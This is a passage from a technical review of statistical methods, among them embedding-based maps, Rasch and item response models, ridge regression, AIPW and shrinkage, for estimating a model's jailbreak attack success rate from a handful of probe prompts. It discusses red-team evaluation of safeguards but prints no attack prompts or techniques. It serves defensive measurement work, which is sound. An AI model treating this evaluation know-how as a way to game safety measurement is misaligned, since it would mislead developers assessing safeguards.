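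When the reference set is small, the error can depend heavily on which models are in it. In the benchmark tests, Helm and colleagues repeatedly drew 20 reference models at random and combined the DKPS prediction with the direct estimate. On medical exam questions, a typical target had an average error below 0.07 for a quarter of the draws and above 0.17 for another quarter.

The condition on repeats is hard to meet. It concerns growth rates, so it doesn't fix r for a given n, but with 50 reference models n³ is already 125,000. The jailbreak study collected one response per prompt at temperature 1.0, so the temperature-0 exception doesn't apply. Random variation in the responses adds to every distance, and two runs of the same model are placed at different points. Helm and colleagues cite the theorem to support predicting ASRs, but their data don't satisfy this condition.

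The smoothness assumption is the weakest of the three when probes are scarce. With a single probe, two models that give the same response have a distance of zero, so the assumption implies that they have the same ASR over the whole pool. But a model that complies with 10% of the prompts and one that complies with 60% can easily refuse the same question in the same words. The cached-responses paper states that with fewer than M probes the assumption holds only "in a probabilistic sense". A one-probe prediction therefore has a minimum error that depends on how much ASRs vary among models that answer that probe alike. Adding reference models can't lower this minimum, but adding probes does, because two models that agree on 20 prompts probably agree on most of the rest.

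DKPS can still beat the direct estimate with one probe, because the direct estimate is then always 0 or 1. But if the population's rates have a standard deviation of 0.17, as in the evenly spaced Gemma example, the population mean also beats the direct estimate, without using any probes. A prediction method has to beat the population mean to be worth using, and the theorem doesn't cover that comparison.

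It also doesn't cover the regression line. If ASRs rise steeply across one part of the map and level off in another, a straight line will fit both parts poorly, no matter how many reference models there are. Still, on the four benchmarks, the line had lower errors than nearest-neighbour prediction at 1, 4 and 16 probes. The evidence for DKPS therefore comes mostly from tests on held-out models, which a later section covers.

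### Choosing probes in advance

Some probes separate models better than others. If every reference model refuses a prompt in the same words, their responses all map to the same point, so the prompt is useless for prediction. The evaluator can check for this in the stored responses before querying the target.

Helm and colleagues propose the following search for m probes:

1. Draw many candidate sets of m prompts at random.
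2. For each set, build the map of the reference models and regress their known success rates on position.
3. Compute R², the share of the variance in those rates that the regression accounts for.
4. Keep the set with the highest R² and use it for every new target.

They tried this with sets of eight questions from a mathematics benchmark. Sets with a higher R² tended to give lower errors on models left out of the fit, and the set with the highest R² had a lower error than the average random set. This advantage shrank as the number of questions grew.

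A high R² can also arise by chance. Eight coordinates unrelated to the success rates still produce an average R² of 8/(n − 1), which is 0.16 with 50 reference models and 0.42 with 20, and searching through many sets favours those that fit well by chance. Scoring each set on reference models left out of the fit is safer. *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression* (Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao, 2026) includes a search that draws 10,000 random sets, fits a regression for each on 75% of the reference models, and keeps the set with the lowest error on the other 25%.

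They found a faster method that usually predicted better. It adds one question at a time, choosing the one with the highest ratio of relevance to redundancy:

(information about the full score) / (average information about the questions already chosen).

Information here means mutual information, a measure of how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. A prompt that every reference model refuses provides none, and a near-copy of a prompt already in the set scores poorly because their information overlaps. Ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty on large coefficients, then predicts the full score from the target's verdicts. A more flexible version also accounts for how pairs of prompts combine.

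Unlike DKPS, this method requires the evaluator to judge the target's responses. It performed poorly when there were very few reference models, and its main results are for sets containing 5% of a benchmark. Five percent of a pool of 2,622 prompts would be 131 probes, more than the budgets considered here. Neither paper tested its selection method on adversarial prompts, and the jailbreak study drew all its probes at random.

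Choosing the most informative probes invalidates the direct estimate, which assumes a random draw. These are often prompts that split the reference models evenly. If most attacks in the pool fail against almost every model, the success rate on these prompts would be much higher than the ASR. An evaluator who wants both estimates can send chosen probes for the map and random ones for the direct estimate, but that divides the budget, whereas responses to random probes can be used for both.

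### Reference models that answered different prompts

DKPS requires responses to the same probes from every model, but stored results are often incomplete. *Benchmark Prediction with Sparse and Unpaired Cached Responses* (Helm, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) describes a public collection of results covering 165 models and 36 benchmarks. Only 15% of the possible model-benchmark pairs had results, and 59% of model pairs had no benchmark in common.

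Their extension of DKPS, the Product Kernel Perspective Space (PKPS), compares responses to similar prompts as well as identical ones. It embeds the prompts as well as the responses and uses two kernels, functions that measure how alike two vectors are. The prompt kernel is 1 for identical prompts and falls towards 0 as they become less alike:

K(u, v) = exp(−|u − v|² / (2σ²)),

where u and v are the vectors of two prompts and σ, the bandwidth, sets how quickly the similarity falls off. The response kernel R is usually the dot product of two response vectors. The affinity between models i and h is a weighted average of R over every pairing of one of i's responses with one of h's, with K as the weight:

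A_ih = (sum of K × R over all pairings) / (sum of K over all pairings).

The squared distance is then

D_ih² = A_ii + A_hh − 2A_ih.

As before, the method then applies classical multidimensional scaling and predicts the rate from the model's position, here using a distance-weighted average over the five nearest models.

Suppose two models have each answered one prompt about fraud and one about weapons, and all four prompts are different. Let K be 0.9 for two different prompts on the same topic and 0.1 for prompts on different topics, and let R be 1 if both responses comply or both refuse, and 0 otherwise. If both models comply on fraud and refuse on weapons, their affinity is (0.9 + 0.9)/2 = 0.9. Each model's affinity with itself is 2/2.2, or 0.91, so the distance between them is 0.13. If the second model instead refuses on fraud and complies on weapons, the affinity drops to 0.1 and the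 distance rises to 1.27. DKPS could not compare these models because they have no prompt in common.

DKPS is the special case in which K is 1 for identical prompts and 0 for all others. With this K, if two models have answered the same m probes, A_ih is the average dot product of their responses to each probe, and D_ih² is the mean squared distance between those responses, as in DKPS.

The weights only help when the models have answered several prompts. If each has answered just one, K appears once in both the numerator and the denominator and cancels, so the method compares the two responses with full weight even if the prompts are unrelated.

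Helm and colleagues choose σ by testing a range of values, including the DKPS limit of zero, on held-out reference models. They prove that, given enough reference models, PKPS with a cautious version of this rule does no worse than DKPS with high probability, whatever share of prompts the models have in common. If no two models share a prompt, DKPS can do no better than the population mean, and PKPS improves on that to the extent that positions on its map explain differences in scores. As with the earlier theorem, the required number of reference models is unknown. The proof also assumes that the available responses are a random sample of each task. Helm and colleagues point out that in real collections, which models get tested on which tasks depends on the developer, the release date and how well people expect the model to do.

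For jailbreaks, PKPS could let an evaluator reuse responses from several red-teaming projects with different prompts. The evaluator would still need to know the reference models' success rates on the pool in question, under the same judge and attempt budget. The method can even make a prediction for a target model that has answered none of the adversarial prompts, using its responses to other benchmarks. Helm and colleagues tested this kind of prediction on tasks such as mathematics, law and translation, but not on attack success rates.

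## Predicting the probes that were not sent

The methods so far predict only the target's ASR over the whole pool. An evaluator can instead predict the outcome of every prompt in the pool and average the predictions, which can adjust for which prompts happened to be drawn. The stored results on the reference models show how hard each prompt is. If the ten probes in the running example were harder than most of the pool, 3 successes out of 10 understates the target's ASR.

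### The Rasch model

Item response theory is a family of statistical models from educational testing, in which the chance of a correct answer depends on both the person and the question. The Rasch model is the simplest of them and uses one number for each. For jailbreaks, θ is the target's susceptibility, b_j is the difficulty of prompt j, and

chance of success on prompt j = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ − b_j))).

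The logit of this chance, also called the log-odds of success, is θ − b_j. A prompt whose difficulty equals the target's susceptibility works half the time. The prompt works 73% of the time if θ is one unit higher than b_j, and 88% of the time if θ is two units higher. Raising θ increases the chance of success for every prompt but never changes how the prompts rank, so under this model the same prompts are easiest against every target.

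The evaluator estimates the difficulties from the reference models' stored results. The usual procedure starts with rough guesses for every susceptibility and difficulty and compares the successes they predict with the actual ones. It then lowers a prompt's difficulty if the prompt worked on more reference models than predicted, and raises a model's susceptibility if the model complied more often than predicted. It repeats this until the predicted number of successes matches the actual number for every model and every prompt. The resulting values are the maximum-likelihood estimates, which make the stored results most probable. Adding the same constant to every susceptibility and difficulty wouldn't change any prediction, so the evaluator also has to choose a zero point, for example by setting the average susceptibility to 0.

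Suppose 50 reference models all have a susceptibility of 0, and a prompt works on 37 of them. The prompt's log-odds of success are ln(37/13) = 1.05, so its estimated difficulty is −1.05, with a standard error of about 0.3. Difficulties estimated from a few dozen models are therefore approximate.

To fit the target, the evaluator keeps the difficulties fixed and finds the θ at which the predicted number of successes on the probes equals the observed number. The fit depends only on how many probes succeeded, not on which ones. The estimated ASR is then the average predicted chance of success over the whole pool.

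### A worked example

Suppose half the pool has a difficulty of −1 and the other half a difficulty of 1, so the log-odds of success are θ + 1 for the easy prompts and θ − 1 for the hard ones. An evaluator draws five probes at random and gets four easy prompts and one hard one. Three of the five succeed, so the direct estimate is 0.60.

The fitted θ has to satisfy

4 / (1 + exp(−(θ + 1))) + 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ − 1))) = 3.

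At θ = 0 the left side is 3.19, which is slightly too high. At θ = −0.19 the easy prompts have a 69% chance of success and the hard one 23%, for a total of 3.00. The pool is half easy and half hard, so the estimated ASR is (0.69 + 0.23)/2 = 0.46. This is 0.14 below the direct estimate because the fit accounts for the probes being easier than the pool. Uneven draws like this one are common, since with five probes at least four come from the same half of the pool 37.5% of the time.

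If the evaluator had drawn equal numbers of easy and hard prompts, the fit would have returned the direct estimate exactly. The gain comes entirely from removing the luck of the draw, which is the between-prompt part of the variance described earlier. With correct difficulties, the variance of the Rasch estimate is approximately

(average of x(1 − x)) / m,

where x is a prompt's chance of success. In the example this is 21% lower than the variance of the direct estimate. With difficulties of −3 and 3 and a susceptibility of 0, it would be 82% lower, because nearly all the uncertainty would then come from how many easy prompts were among the probes.

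If the probes are random, the estimate converges to the true rate as the number of probes grows, even if the difficulties are wrong. This is because the fit makes the average prediction on the probes equal the observed share of successes, and averages over many random probes approach the averages over the pool. Before it converges, the estimate can be noisier than the direct estimate.

Hand-picking the probes removes this protection. Suppose a new system prompt blocks most of the usual easy attacks, so that easy prompts work 20% of the time and hard ones 60%, for a true ASR of 40%. If an evaluator sends five easy probes and one succeeds, the Rasch model predicts that hard prompts will work only 3% of the time and estimates the ASR at 12%.

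### When every probe fails

If all the probes fail, the likelihood keeps rising as the susceptibility θ falls, so the maximum-likelihood estimate of θ is minus infinity and the estimated ASR is 0. If all the probes succeed, the estimated ASR is 1 by the same reasoning. With a single probe, one of these two cases always happens, so the fit is no better than the direct estimate.

A prior on θ solves this problem. The evaluator already has susceptibilities for the reference models and can treat the target's as a draw from a normal distribution with the same mean and standard deviation s. The most probable θ then satisfies

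successes observed − successes predicted = (θ − mean) / s².

Suppose the same five probes, four easy and one hard, all fail. With a prior mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the fitted θ is −1.54 and the estimated ASR is 0.22. With a standard deviation of 2, they fall to −2.66 and 0.09. The result depends heavily on the prior because five failures rule out high susceptibilities but barely distinguish between low ones. With three successes, the first prior moves the estimated ASR only from 0.46 to 0.48.

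The choice of reference models therefore matters most for well-defended targets, where samples often contain no successes. In the running example, versions of the same model with other system prompts would again be the natural choice.

Prompt difficulties need a prior too. Without one, the maximum-likelihood difficulty of an attack that failed against every reference model is infinite, which implies that the attack can never work on any target.

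### tinyBenchmarks

Maia Polo, Weber and colleagues (2024) introduced this approach in *tinyBenchmarks* to estimate language models' benchmark scores. Other researchers had already used item response theory to rank language models and to find uninformative questions, but according to *tinyBenchmarks*, nobody had used it to estimate a full score from a subset of questions.

Their model is more flexible than Rasch. Each language model has several abilities instead of one, and each question has a list of weights, α_j, that determine how much each ability matters for it. The log-odds of a correct answer are

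α_j1 θ_1 + α_j2 θ_2 + … − β_j,

where β_j is similar to a difficulty. The Rasch model is the special case with one ability and every weight equal to 1. Maia Polo and colleagues put normal priors on all these quantities when fitting the reference models, and chose between 2, 5, 10 and 15 abilities by testing predictions on held-out data. They then fitted a new model's abilities by maximum likelihood. The estimated score combines the observed outcomes on the questions the model answered with the predicted chances on the rest.

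They also selected the questions. One method represents each question by its fitted weights and β_j, groups similar questions into clusters, and sends the most central question from each cluster. A weighted average of the answers, with weights proportional to cluster size, is already an estimate of the full score. Their best method averages this with the prediction from item response theory. (The weights in such averages are the subject of the next section.)

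With 100 questions per dataset, the average error was about 2 percentage points on four benchmark collections. One of the datasets was MMLU, a multiple-choice test with about 14,000 questions. In a test on 99 held-out models, the error on MMLU stayed below about 4 points for all but one, which had an extremely low score. The method also worked well when it was fitted to older models and tested on newer ones.

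In another experiment, closer to the case of a changed system prompt, Maia Polo and colleagues used results from eight Llama models that had answered 750 questions, each worded according to 15 instruction templates. The method predicted scores well even for templates that were not in the fitting data, which suggests that difficulties can carry over between prompt formats. But rewording an instruction is a milder change than adding a safeguard, which may block some kinds of attack but not others. They also expect larger errors for models that fail simple questions while answering complicated ones, and they recommend regularly refitting the questions' parameters with newer models.

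An evaluator can also choose each probe based on the results so far. Under the Rasch model, a probe with a chance p of success provides p(1 − p) of information about θ. This is 0.25 for a probe that works half the time, but only 0.105 for one that works 88% of the time. The best next probe is therefore one whose difficulty is close to the current estimate of θ. Maia Polo and colleagues got lower errors on MMLU with an early version of adaptive selection, though it took more than five minutes to run. Probes chosen this way are not a random sample, so the estimate depends on the difficulties being right.

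### Tests with fewer questions

The 100 questions in *tinyBenchmarks* are at the top of the range considered here. In the cached-responses paper, Helm and colleagues tested the Rasch model with 1, 4, 16 and 64 random questions. On law, medicine and mathematics, its MAE was between 10% and 21% lower than the direct estimate's at every size. With 16 medical questions, for example, it was 0.073 instead of 0.087. With one question it was still between 0.31 and 0.40 on the three tasks, far above the population mean's, as one would expect from a fit with a weak prior or none. (On jailbreak probes, the Rasch model had lower errors than DKPS alone from ten probes upward.)

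The Rasch model did much worse on translation. Its MAE was 0.133 with 16 questions and 0.128 with 64, while the direct estimate's fell from 0.035 to 0.020. The translation task uses partial scores between 0 and 1, but the Rasch model only handles outcomes of 0 or 1. A common fix is to count every score above a threshold as a success, choosing the threshold that keeps the average over the reference models about the same. The average for an individual model can still change a lot, and asking more questions doesn't correct that. Evaluators who grade harmful responses on a scale will probably have the same problem.

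Estimating the difficulties also requires a well-filled table of reference results. Helm and colleagues ran a test on 18 tasks and 93 models, with only eight responses per model on each task. Item response theory had a mean absolute error of 0.343, compared with 0.092 for the direct estimate. One of the tasks has 1,000 questions, so each question received less than one response on average, far too few to estimate its difficulty.

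Even with complete reference data, the advantage of prediction over the direct estimate shrinks as the number of probes grows. *Random Is Almost Enough?* (2026) compares the two approaches on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions. With 2% of the questions, the tinyBenchmarks method had an average error of 6.2 percentage points, compared with 8.3 for the plain mean of random questions. With 20%, the errors were 2.3 and 2.4.

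### Regression on the probe outcomes

The ridge regression from the previous section predicts the full score from the individual outcomes, without first estimating any difficulties. Each reference model supplies one data point, consisting of its outcomes on the m probes and its ASR on the full pool. The evaluator fits

predicted ASR = w_0 + w_1 Y_1 + … + w_m Y_m

and inserts the target's outcomes. The Rasch fit depends only on how many probes succeeded, whereas here each probe has its own weight, so an attack that works only on very susceptible models can raise the prediction more than one that works on almost everything.

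Bowyer and colleagues compared this approach with item response theory on 13 benchmarks with right-or-wrong answers, using 15, 30 or 50 reference models. With 30 or 50 models, their regression on questions chosen for relevance and low redundancy had the lowest errors, particularly when it included products of pairs of outcomes. Keeping tinyBenchmarks' questions but replacing its prediction step with a regression also reduced errors. With very few reference models, the original tinyBenchmarks method was more accurate because the regression had too little data to identify informative questions.

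A regression on 100 probes has 101 coefficients, too many to determine from 50 reference models alone. The ridge penalty makes a fit possible, but Bowyer and colleagues found that the regression's advantage shrank as the questions came to outnumber the reference models.

The penalty also pulls predictions towards the average of the reference models. Bowyer and colleagues found that their method tended to overestimate the lowest scores and underestimate the highest. They advise against using it on models much better or worse than the reference models, since such models may pass or fail every selected question. For jailbreaks, the method would probably overestimate the ASR of an unusually well-defended target. A developer testing a new safeguard could then underestimate how well it works.

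### The difference estimator

Survey statisticians have long used the difference estimator, which starts from a prediction for every prompt and corrects it by the average error on the probes. Machine-learning researchers know it through prediction-powered inference, a set of methods for combining a few true labels with many predicted ones. Let f_j be the predicted outcome on prompt j. The estimate is

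(mean of f_j over the pool) + (mean of Y_j − f_j over the probes).

In the running example, the evaluator could set f_j to the share of reference models on which prompt j succeeded. The mean prediction over the pool is then the average ASR of the reference models, 0.45. Suppose the mean prediction on the ten probes is 0.40. The target's observed rate on them is 0.30, so the mean error is −0.10 and the estimate is 0.45 − 0.10 = 0.35.

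One can also read this as a correction to the direct estimate. On the reference models, the success rate was 0.05 lower for the probes than for the pool, so the estimator adds 0.05 to the observed 0.30.

The estimate is unbiased, however poor the predictions are. Over many random draws of probes, the average of Y_j on the probes is the true ASR, p, and the average of f_j on the probes is the pool mean of f_j. The expected estimate is therefore

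(pool mean of f_j) + p − (pool mean of f_j) = p.

The argument holds only if the evaluator draws the probes at random and fixes the predictions before seeing the target's outcomes. A predictor fitted to the probes will have smaller errors on them than on the rest of the pool, which makes the correction too small. In the extreme case, a predictor that memorised the ten outcomes would have no error on the probes, so the estimator would leave its other 2,612 predictions uncorrected. The correction also changes nothing when the predictions come from a maximum-likelihood Rasch fit to the same probes, because that fit makes the errors on the probes sum to zero.

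An evaluator who wants to use the target's own outcomes to improve the predictions can split the probes in half. The evaluator fits the predictor to one half, measures its errors on the other, then swaps the halves and averages the two estimates. With ten probes, each fit would use only five outcomes, so predictions based on the reference models alone are probably better.

The difference estimate can fall below 0 or above 1, unlike an average of predicted chances. If all ten probes failed and the mean prediction on them was 0.50, the estimate would be 0.45 − 0.50 = −0.05. Raising it to 0 always moves it closer to the true rate, which can't be negative, but the estimator is then no longer exactly unbiased.

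### How much the correction gains

The variance of the difference estimate depends on how much the prediction errors vary from prompt to prompt. Let s_Y be the standard deviation of the target's outcomes over the pool, s_f the standard deviation of the predictions, and ρ their correlation. For a large pool, the variance is

(s_Y² + s_f² − 2ρ s_Y s_f) / m,

while the direct estimate's is s_Y² / m. The correction therefore helps only if s_f is less than 2ρ s_Y.

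If the predictions have a correlation of 0.5 with the outcomes, the correction helps most when their standard deviation is half that of the outcomes. The variance of the estimate is then 1 + 0.25 − 0.5 = 0.75 times that of the direct estimate, a reduction of 25%. If the two standard deviations are equal, the factor is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 and the correction doesn't reduce the variance. This happens if an evaluator uses the yes-or-no verdicts of one similar reference model as predictions and that model has about the same ASR as the target. Averaging the verdicts of several models reduces the spread of the predictions and usually raises their correlation with the outcomes.

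The evaluator can also multiply all the predictions by a constant chosen in advance, which leaves the estimate unbiased. With the best constant, ρ s_Y / s_f, the variance becomes

(1 − ρ²) s_Y² / m.

The constant can come from treating each reference model in turn as the target. The following table gives the resulting gain for ten probes.

| Correlation between predictions and outcomes | Reduction in variance | Random probes needed for the same accuracy without predictions |
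|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 9% | 11 |
| 0.5 | 25% | 13 |
| 0.7 | 51% | 20 |
| 0.9 | 81% | 53 |

A high correlation is hard to reach because single outcomes are partly random. Even with every prompt's exact chance of success, a predictor couldn't determine whether a prompt with a 50% chance would work on a particular attempt. The largest possible ρ² is the between-prompt share of the variance. In Miller's example that share is one third, so predicting from the exact chances would give a correlation of 0.58 and remove only a third of the variance.

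In the running example, a correlation of 0.5 would lower the standard error from about 0.145 to 0.126. The uncorrected prediction of 0.45 has a typical error of 0.12, so removing its bias would not reduce the error at ten probes. A weighted average has some bias but a lower variance, and can have a smaller error than either estimate.

A poor predictor can increase the number of labels needed. In a deforestation analysis in *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023), a simple linear regression replaced the usual gradient-boosted tree (a flexible prediction method). The corrected method then needed 40 labelled data points to reject a hypothesis that the ordinary method rejected with 35. The corrected method also needed more labels in an analysis of protein structures, 869 compared with 652, because there were only 1,000 unlabelled data points and the average prediction was itself uncertain. An evaluator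 with predictions for every prompt in a fixed pool avoids this second problem, because the mean prediction for the pool is known exactly.

### Corrected and uncorrected predictions compared

Zhang, Dorner and Hardt compared 11 methods on 19 benchmarks in *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark* (2025), with results from at least 84 models on each benchmark. One method was augmented inverse propensity weighting (AIPW), which has the same formula as the difference estimator when probes are drawn at random from a fixed pool. For each target model, they fitted a ridge regression that predicted its outcome on a question from the reference models' outcomes on that question. They used the same questions to fit the regression and to compute the correction, so the estimate is not exactly unbiased, but it converges to the true score as the number of questions grows.

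They tested every method in two settings. In the first, they assigned models at random to the reference and target groups. In the second, they used the lowest-scoring half as reference models and the top 30% as targets, as when a developer evaluates a new model that outperforms its predecessors. The table gives average errors in percentage points, with 50 questions per target.

| Method | Targets similar to the reference models | Targets stronger than the reference models |
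|---|---|---|
| Direct estimate | 4.8 | 4.6 |
| Regression on random questions | 2.9 | 13.6 |
| Item response theory | 3.5 | 5.1 |
| Item response theory averaged with a weighted score | 3.3 | 4.7 |
| AIPW | 3.3 | 4.0 |

Regression was among the most accurate methods for targets similar to the reference models, but among the worst for stronger ones. More questions barely reduced its error on stronger targets, which was still 11.1 points with 200 questions, compared with 2.0 for the direct estimate. Item response theory lost much less accuracy, probably because its formula allows a target to have a higher ability than any reference model. AIPW was the only method that beat the direct estimate on average in both settings, and for stronger targets it did so on 18 of the 19 benchmarks. But with 200 questions, its advantage for stronger targets had almost disappeared.

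Bowyer and colleagues confirmed this pattern. AIPW was the best method in their test on stronger models, but it did worse than regression when the targets resembled the reference models. When they held out whole model families, the methods differed less in accuracy, and regression was still generally the most accurate.

These benchmarks measure accuracy, so the results apply to jailbreaks only by analogy. A target that is better defended than any reference model corresponds to a stronger model on the benchmarks. Developers hope to produce such a target with a new safeguard, and an uncorrected regression is a risky way to estimate its jailbreak success rate.

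AIPW also works less well for unusual targets. Zhang and colleagues measured how often each target's right and wrong answers matched those of the reference models, beyond the agreement expected by chance from their scores. The less a target matched, the larger the estimation error tended to be under almost every method except the direct estimate. On ImageNet, an image-recognition benchmark, AIPW with 50 questions had a lower average error than the direct estimate with 100, but the direct estimate was more accurate for the least similar models.

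In Zhang and colleagues' averages for similar targets, regression with 50 questions had an error of 2.9 points, while the direct estimate with 100 had an error of 3.3. This doesn't support their conclusion that no method beats a direct estimate given twice as many questions. AIPW with 50 questions also had an error of 3.3 points, so it saved about half the queries. But when a target query costs a fraction of a cent, sending 50 more probes may be easier than assembling the reference results.

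## Weighting the direct and the prior-based estimate

The evaluator in the running example has two estimates of the same success rate. The direct estimate is 0.30, from 3 successes in 10 probes. The prediction from the reference models is 0.45, with a typical error, tau, of 0.12. A combined estimate is a weighted average of the two:

combined estimate = w × (direct estimate) + (1 − w) × (prior-based estimate).

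The best weight depends on how far each estimate tends to be from the true rate.

### The weight with the smallest error

Let v be the variance of the direct estimate. With randomly drawn probes the direct estimate has no bias, so v is also its mean squared error. The error of the combined estimate is w times the direct estimate's error plus (1 − w) times the prediction's error. If the two errors are independent, their product averages zero, and the mean squared error of the combined estimate is

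w² v + (1 − w)² tau².

Setting the derivative with respect to w, 2wv − 2(1 − w)tau², to zero gives

w = tau² / (v + tau²).

With this weight the mean squared error is v × tau² / (v + tau²), which is lower than both v and tau².

The variance v equals p(1 − p)/m, and p is unknown. If the evaluator substitutes the direct estimate of 0.30, v is 0.021, w is 0.41 and the combined estimate is 0.39. But this substitution fails when no probe succeeds, because the estimated v is then 0, w is 1 and the combined estimate is 0. The evaluator therefore discards the prediction when the probes provide the least information.

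A safer choice is to average p(1 − p) over the rates that the prediction makes plausible. If those rates have mean μ and standard deviation tau, the average is μ(1 − μ) − tau². In the running example this is 0.2475 − 0.0144 = 0.2331, so for ten probes v is 0.0233 and w is 0.38, regardless of how the probes turn out.

The weight doesn't need to be exact. A weight that differs from the best one by d adds d²(v + tau²) to the mean squared error. Using 0.5 instead of 0.38 raises the typical error of the combined estimate only from 0.094 to 0.097. Any weight between 0 and 0.76 gives a smaller error than either estimate alone.

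Misjudging tau can add more error. Suppose the evaluator believes that tau is 0.12 and uses a weight of 0.38, but the prediction method's true typical error on targets like this one is 0.20. The combined estimate then has a typical error of 0.135, whereas the right weight would have given 0.117. This is still slightly better than the direct estimate's typical error of 0.144. If the true tau were above about 0.21, the direct estimate alone would be more accurate than the combined estimate with this weight.

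### A prior that counts as extra probes

The same weight follows from Bayes' rule if the evaluator describes the prediction as a Beta distribution. Beta(a, b) gives each possible rate p a density proportional to p^(a−1) × (1 − p)^(b−1). The chance of a particular sequence of m outcomes with s successes is p^s × (1 − p)^(m−s). Multiplying the two gives another Beta distribution, Beta(a + s, b + m − s), with mean

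(a + s) / (a + b + m).

This is what the evaluator would get by adding a imaginary successes and b imaginary failures to the real ones. Written as a weighted average of the direct estimate, s/m, and the prior mean, a/(a + b), it has the weight

w = m / (m + a + b).

The prior therefore counts as a + b extra probes. The Bayesian interval for the direct estimate used Beta(1, 1), which treats all rates as equally likely and counts as two extra probes.

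To convert a prediction μ with typical error tau into a Beta distribution, the evaluator matches the mean and standard deviation:

a + b = μ(1 − μ)/tau² − 1, with a = μ(a + b).

For a mean of 0.45 and an error of 0.12, a + b is 16.2, so the prior is about Beta(7.3, 8.9) and the prediction counts as much as about 16 probes. After 3 successes in 10 probes, the distribution becomes Beta(10.3, 15.9), with a mean of 0.39 and a standard deviation of 0.09. The weight on the direct estimate is 10/26.2 = 0.38, the same value the previous formula gives when v uses p(1 − p) averaged over the prior.

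The next table shows how the weight changes with the number of probes for three values of tau, with the predicted rate fixed at 0.45. The last two columns give typical errors for a tau of 0.12.

| Probes (m) | w if tau = 0.06 (prior worth 68 probes) | w if tau = 0.12 (16 probes) | w if tau = 0.20 (5 probes) | Error of direct estimate | Error of combined estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.16 | 0.483 | 0.116 |
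| 10 | 0.13 | 0.38 | 0.66 | 0.153 | 0.094 |
| 50 | 0.42 | 0.76 | 0.91 | 0.068 | 0.059 |
| 100 | 0.60 | 0.86 | 0.95 | 0.048 | 0.045 |

With one probe, the combined estimate is hardly better than the prediction alone, which has an error of 0.12, and with 100 probes it is hardly better than the direct estimate. The gain over both is largest in between, when the number of probes is close to the number the prior is equivalent to.

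The table keeps tau fixed as the number of probes grows. This is right for a population or family mean, which doesn't depend on the probes. A prediction from a map of the models' responses gets more accurate with more probes, so the weight on the direct estimate should rise more slowly than the table shows.

If all ten probes had failed, the Beta prior would give an estimate of 7.3/26.2 = 0.28, which is above 0.26, the 95% upper bound from the ten failures alone. An evaluator who sees such a result should doubt that the prior fits this target.

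### When both estimates use the same responses

The formula tau²/(v + tau²) assumes that the errors of the direct and prior-based estimates are independent. This holds when the prior-based estimate is a population mean, because its error on a given target doesn't depend on which probes the evaluator draws. DKPS and the Rasch model violate the assumption because they use the target's responses to the same probes as the direct estimate.

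The correlation comes mainly from luck that is specific to the target. The target may have complied with a few prompts that it would usually refuse, or the draw may have included prompts that exploit a weakness its neighbours on the map don't have. Either would raise the direct estimate and also move the target towards more susceptible models, so both estimates would be too high. An easy draw of probes matters less because the reference models answered the same probes. Easy prompts make all the models look more compliant and barely change the target's position among them.

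Let c be the covariance of the two errors, meaning the average of their product when both average zero. The mean squared error of the combined estimate gains a term, 2w(1 − w)c, and the best weight becomes

w = (tau² − c) / (v + tau² − 2c).

In the running example with ten probes, an error correlation of 0.5 makes c equal to 0.0092. The best weight falls from 0.38 to 0.27, and the typical error of the combined estimate rises from 0.094 to 0.114. The prediction alone has a typical error of 0.12, so most of the benefit of combining is lost.

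An evaluator who overlooks the correlation and keeps the weight of 0.38 gets an error of 0.115, hardly worse than with the best weight. But the formula for independent errors gives 0.094, so the evaluator would report too small a margin of error.

If c equals tau², the best weight is 0, which happens when the prediction already uses the verdicts as well as possible. For example, with correct difficulties, the Rasch estimate removes the direct estimate's error from which probes happened to be drawn, and averaging the two estimates would put some of that error back. If c is larger than tau², the formula gives a negative weight, and evaluators who restrict w to between 0 and 1 would use 0.

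An evaluator can estimate c from the reference models by treating each in turn as the target, computing both estimates from the same probes, and averaging the product of the two errors. The evaluator can instead build the map from one set of probes and compute the direct estimate from another. This removes most of the correlation between the errors but leaves fewer probes for each estimate.

### Shrinkage and small-area estimation

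Statisticians call this kind of averaging shrinkage, because it pulls a noisy estimate towards a more stable value. James and Stein showed in 1961 that it can help even when the quantities being estimated are unrelated. Suppose someone measures three or more unknown means, each with normal errors of the same known variance. Pulling all the measurements towards a fixed value, by an amount calculated from the data, gives a lower expected total squared error than using the measurements unchanged, whatever the true means are.

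Efron and Morris developed the method in the 1970s and related it to empirical Bayes, which uses data from many similar problems to estimate the prior for each one. *Sharp regret bounds for empirical Bayes and compound decision problems* (2021) credits empirical Bayes to Robbins, who proposed it in the 1950s. With many independent observations, an analyst can do almost as well on average as someone who knew the true prior. For jailbreaks, these observations come from the reference models.

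James and Stein's guarantee covers the total error over all the quantities, so shrinkage can make an individual estimate worse. If the target in the running example had a true ASR of 0.05, the combined estimate would average about 0.30, while the direct estimate would average 0.05 with a standard error of 0.07.

The closest precedent for combining probes with predictions comes from official surveys. Fay and Herriot (1979) wanted to estimate income in places with fewer than 1,000 people, where a national survey has few respondents. Their method averages the survey's figure for a place with a regression prediction based on other data about it. According to *On estimation of mean squared errors of benchmarked empirical Bayes estimators* (2013), the weight on the regression is

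D / (σ_u² + D),

where D is the sampling variance of the survey figure and σ_u² is the variance of the places' true incomes around the regression. With D as v and σ_u² as tau², this is exactly 1 − w. Survey statisticians call such averages composite estimators. The target model corresponds to a small town, and the reference models provide the regression.

### Estimating tau

An evaluator with full results for the reference models can predict each one's ASR from the others and estimate tau from the prediction errors. With 50 models and roughly normal errors, this estimate has a relative standard error of about 10%. In the running example, that uncertainty would put w between about 0.33 and 0.43, which makes little difference to accuracy. With five models, the relative standard error is about 32%.

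Earlier targets may have had only a few probes each, so that their true rates are unknown too. Fogliato, Akpinar and colleagues (2024), in *Precise Model Benchmarking with Only a Few Observations*, dealt with this problem when estimating language models' accuracy on individual topics within a benchmark. The gap between a direct estimate and a prediction includes the sampling error of the direct estimate, so they subtract it:

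tau² = average of [(direct estimate − prediction)² − v],

replacing any negative result with 0. Suppose 20 earlier targets had 50 probes each, and the squared gaps average 0.020. If v is about 0.0047, tau² is about 0.0153 and tau is 0.12. Replacing a negative result with 0 has a drawback, since the weight on the direct estimate is then also 0, however many probes the evaluator sends. With few earlier targets this can happen by chance.

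Fogliato and colleagues fitted the regression on one half of their data and estimated tau on the other, then swapped the halves. They did this to avoid measuring the regression's misses on its own training data.

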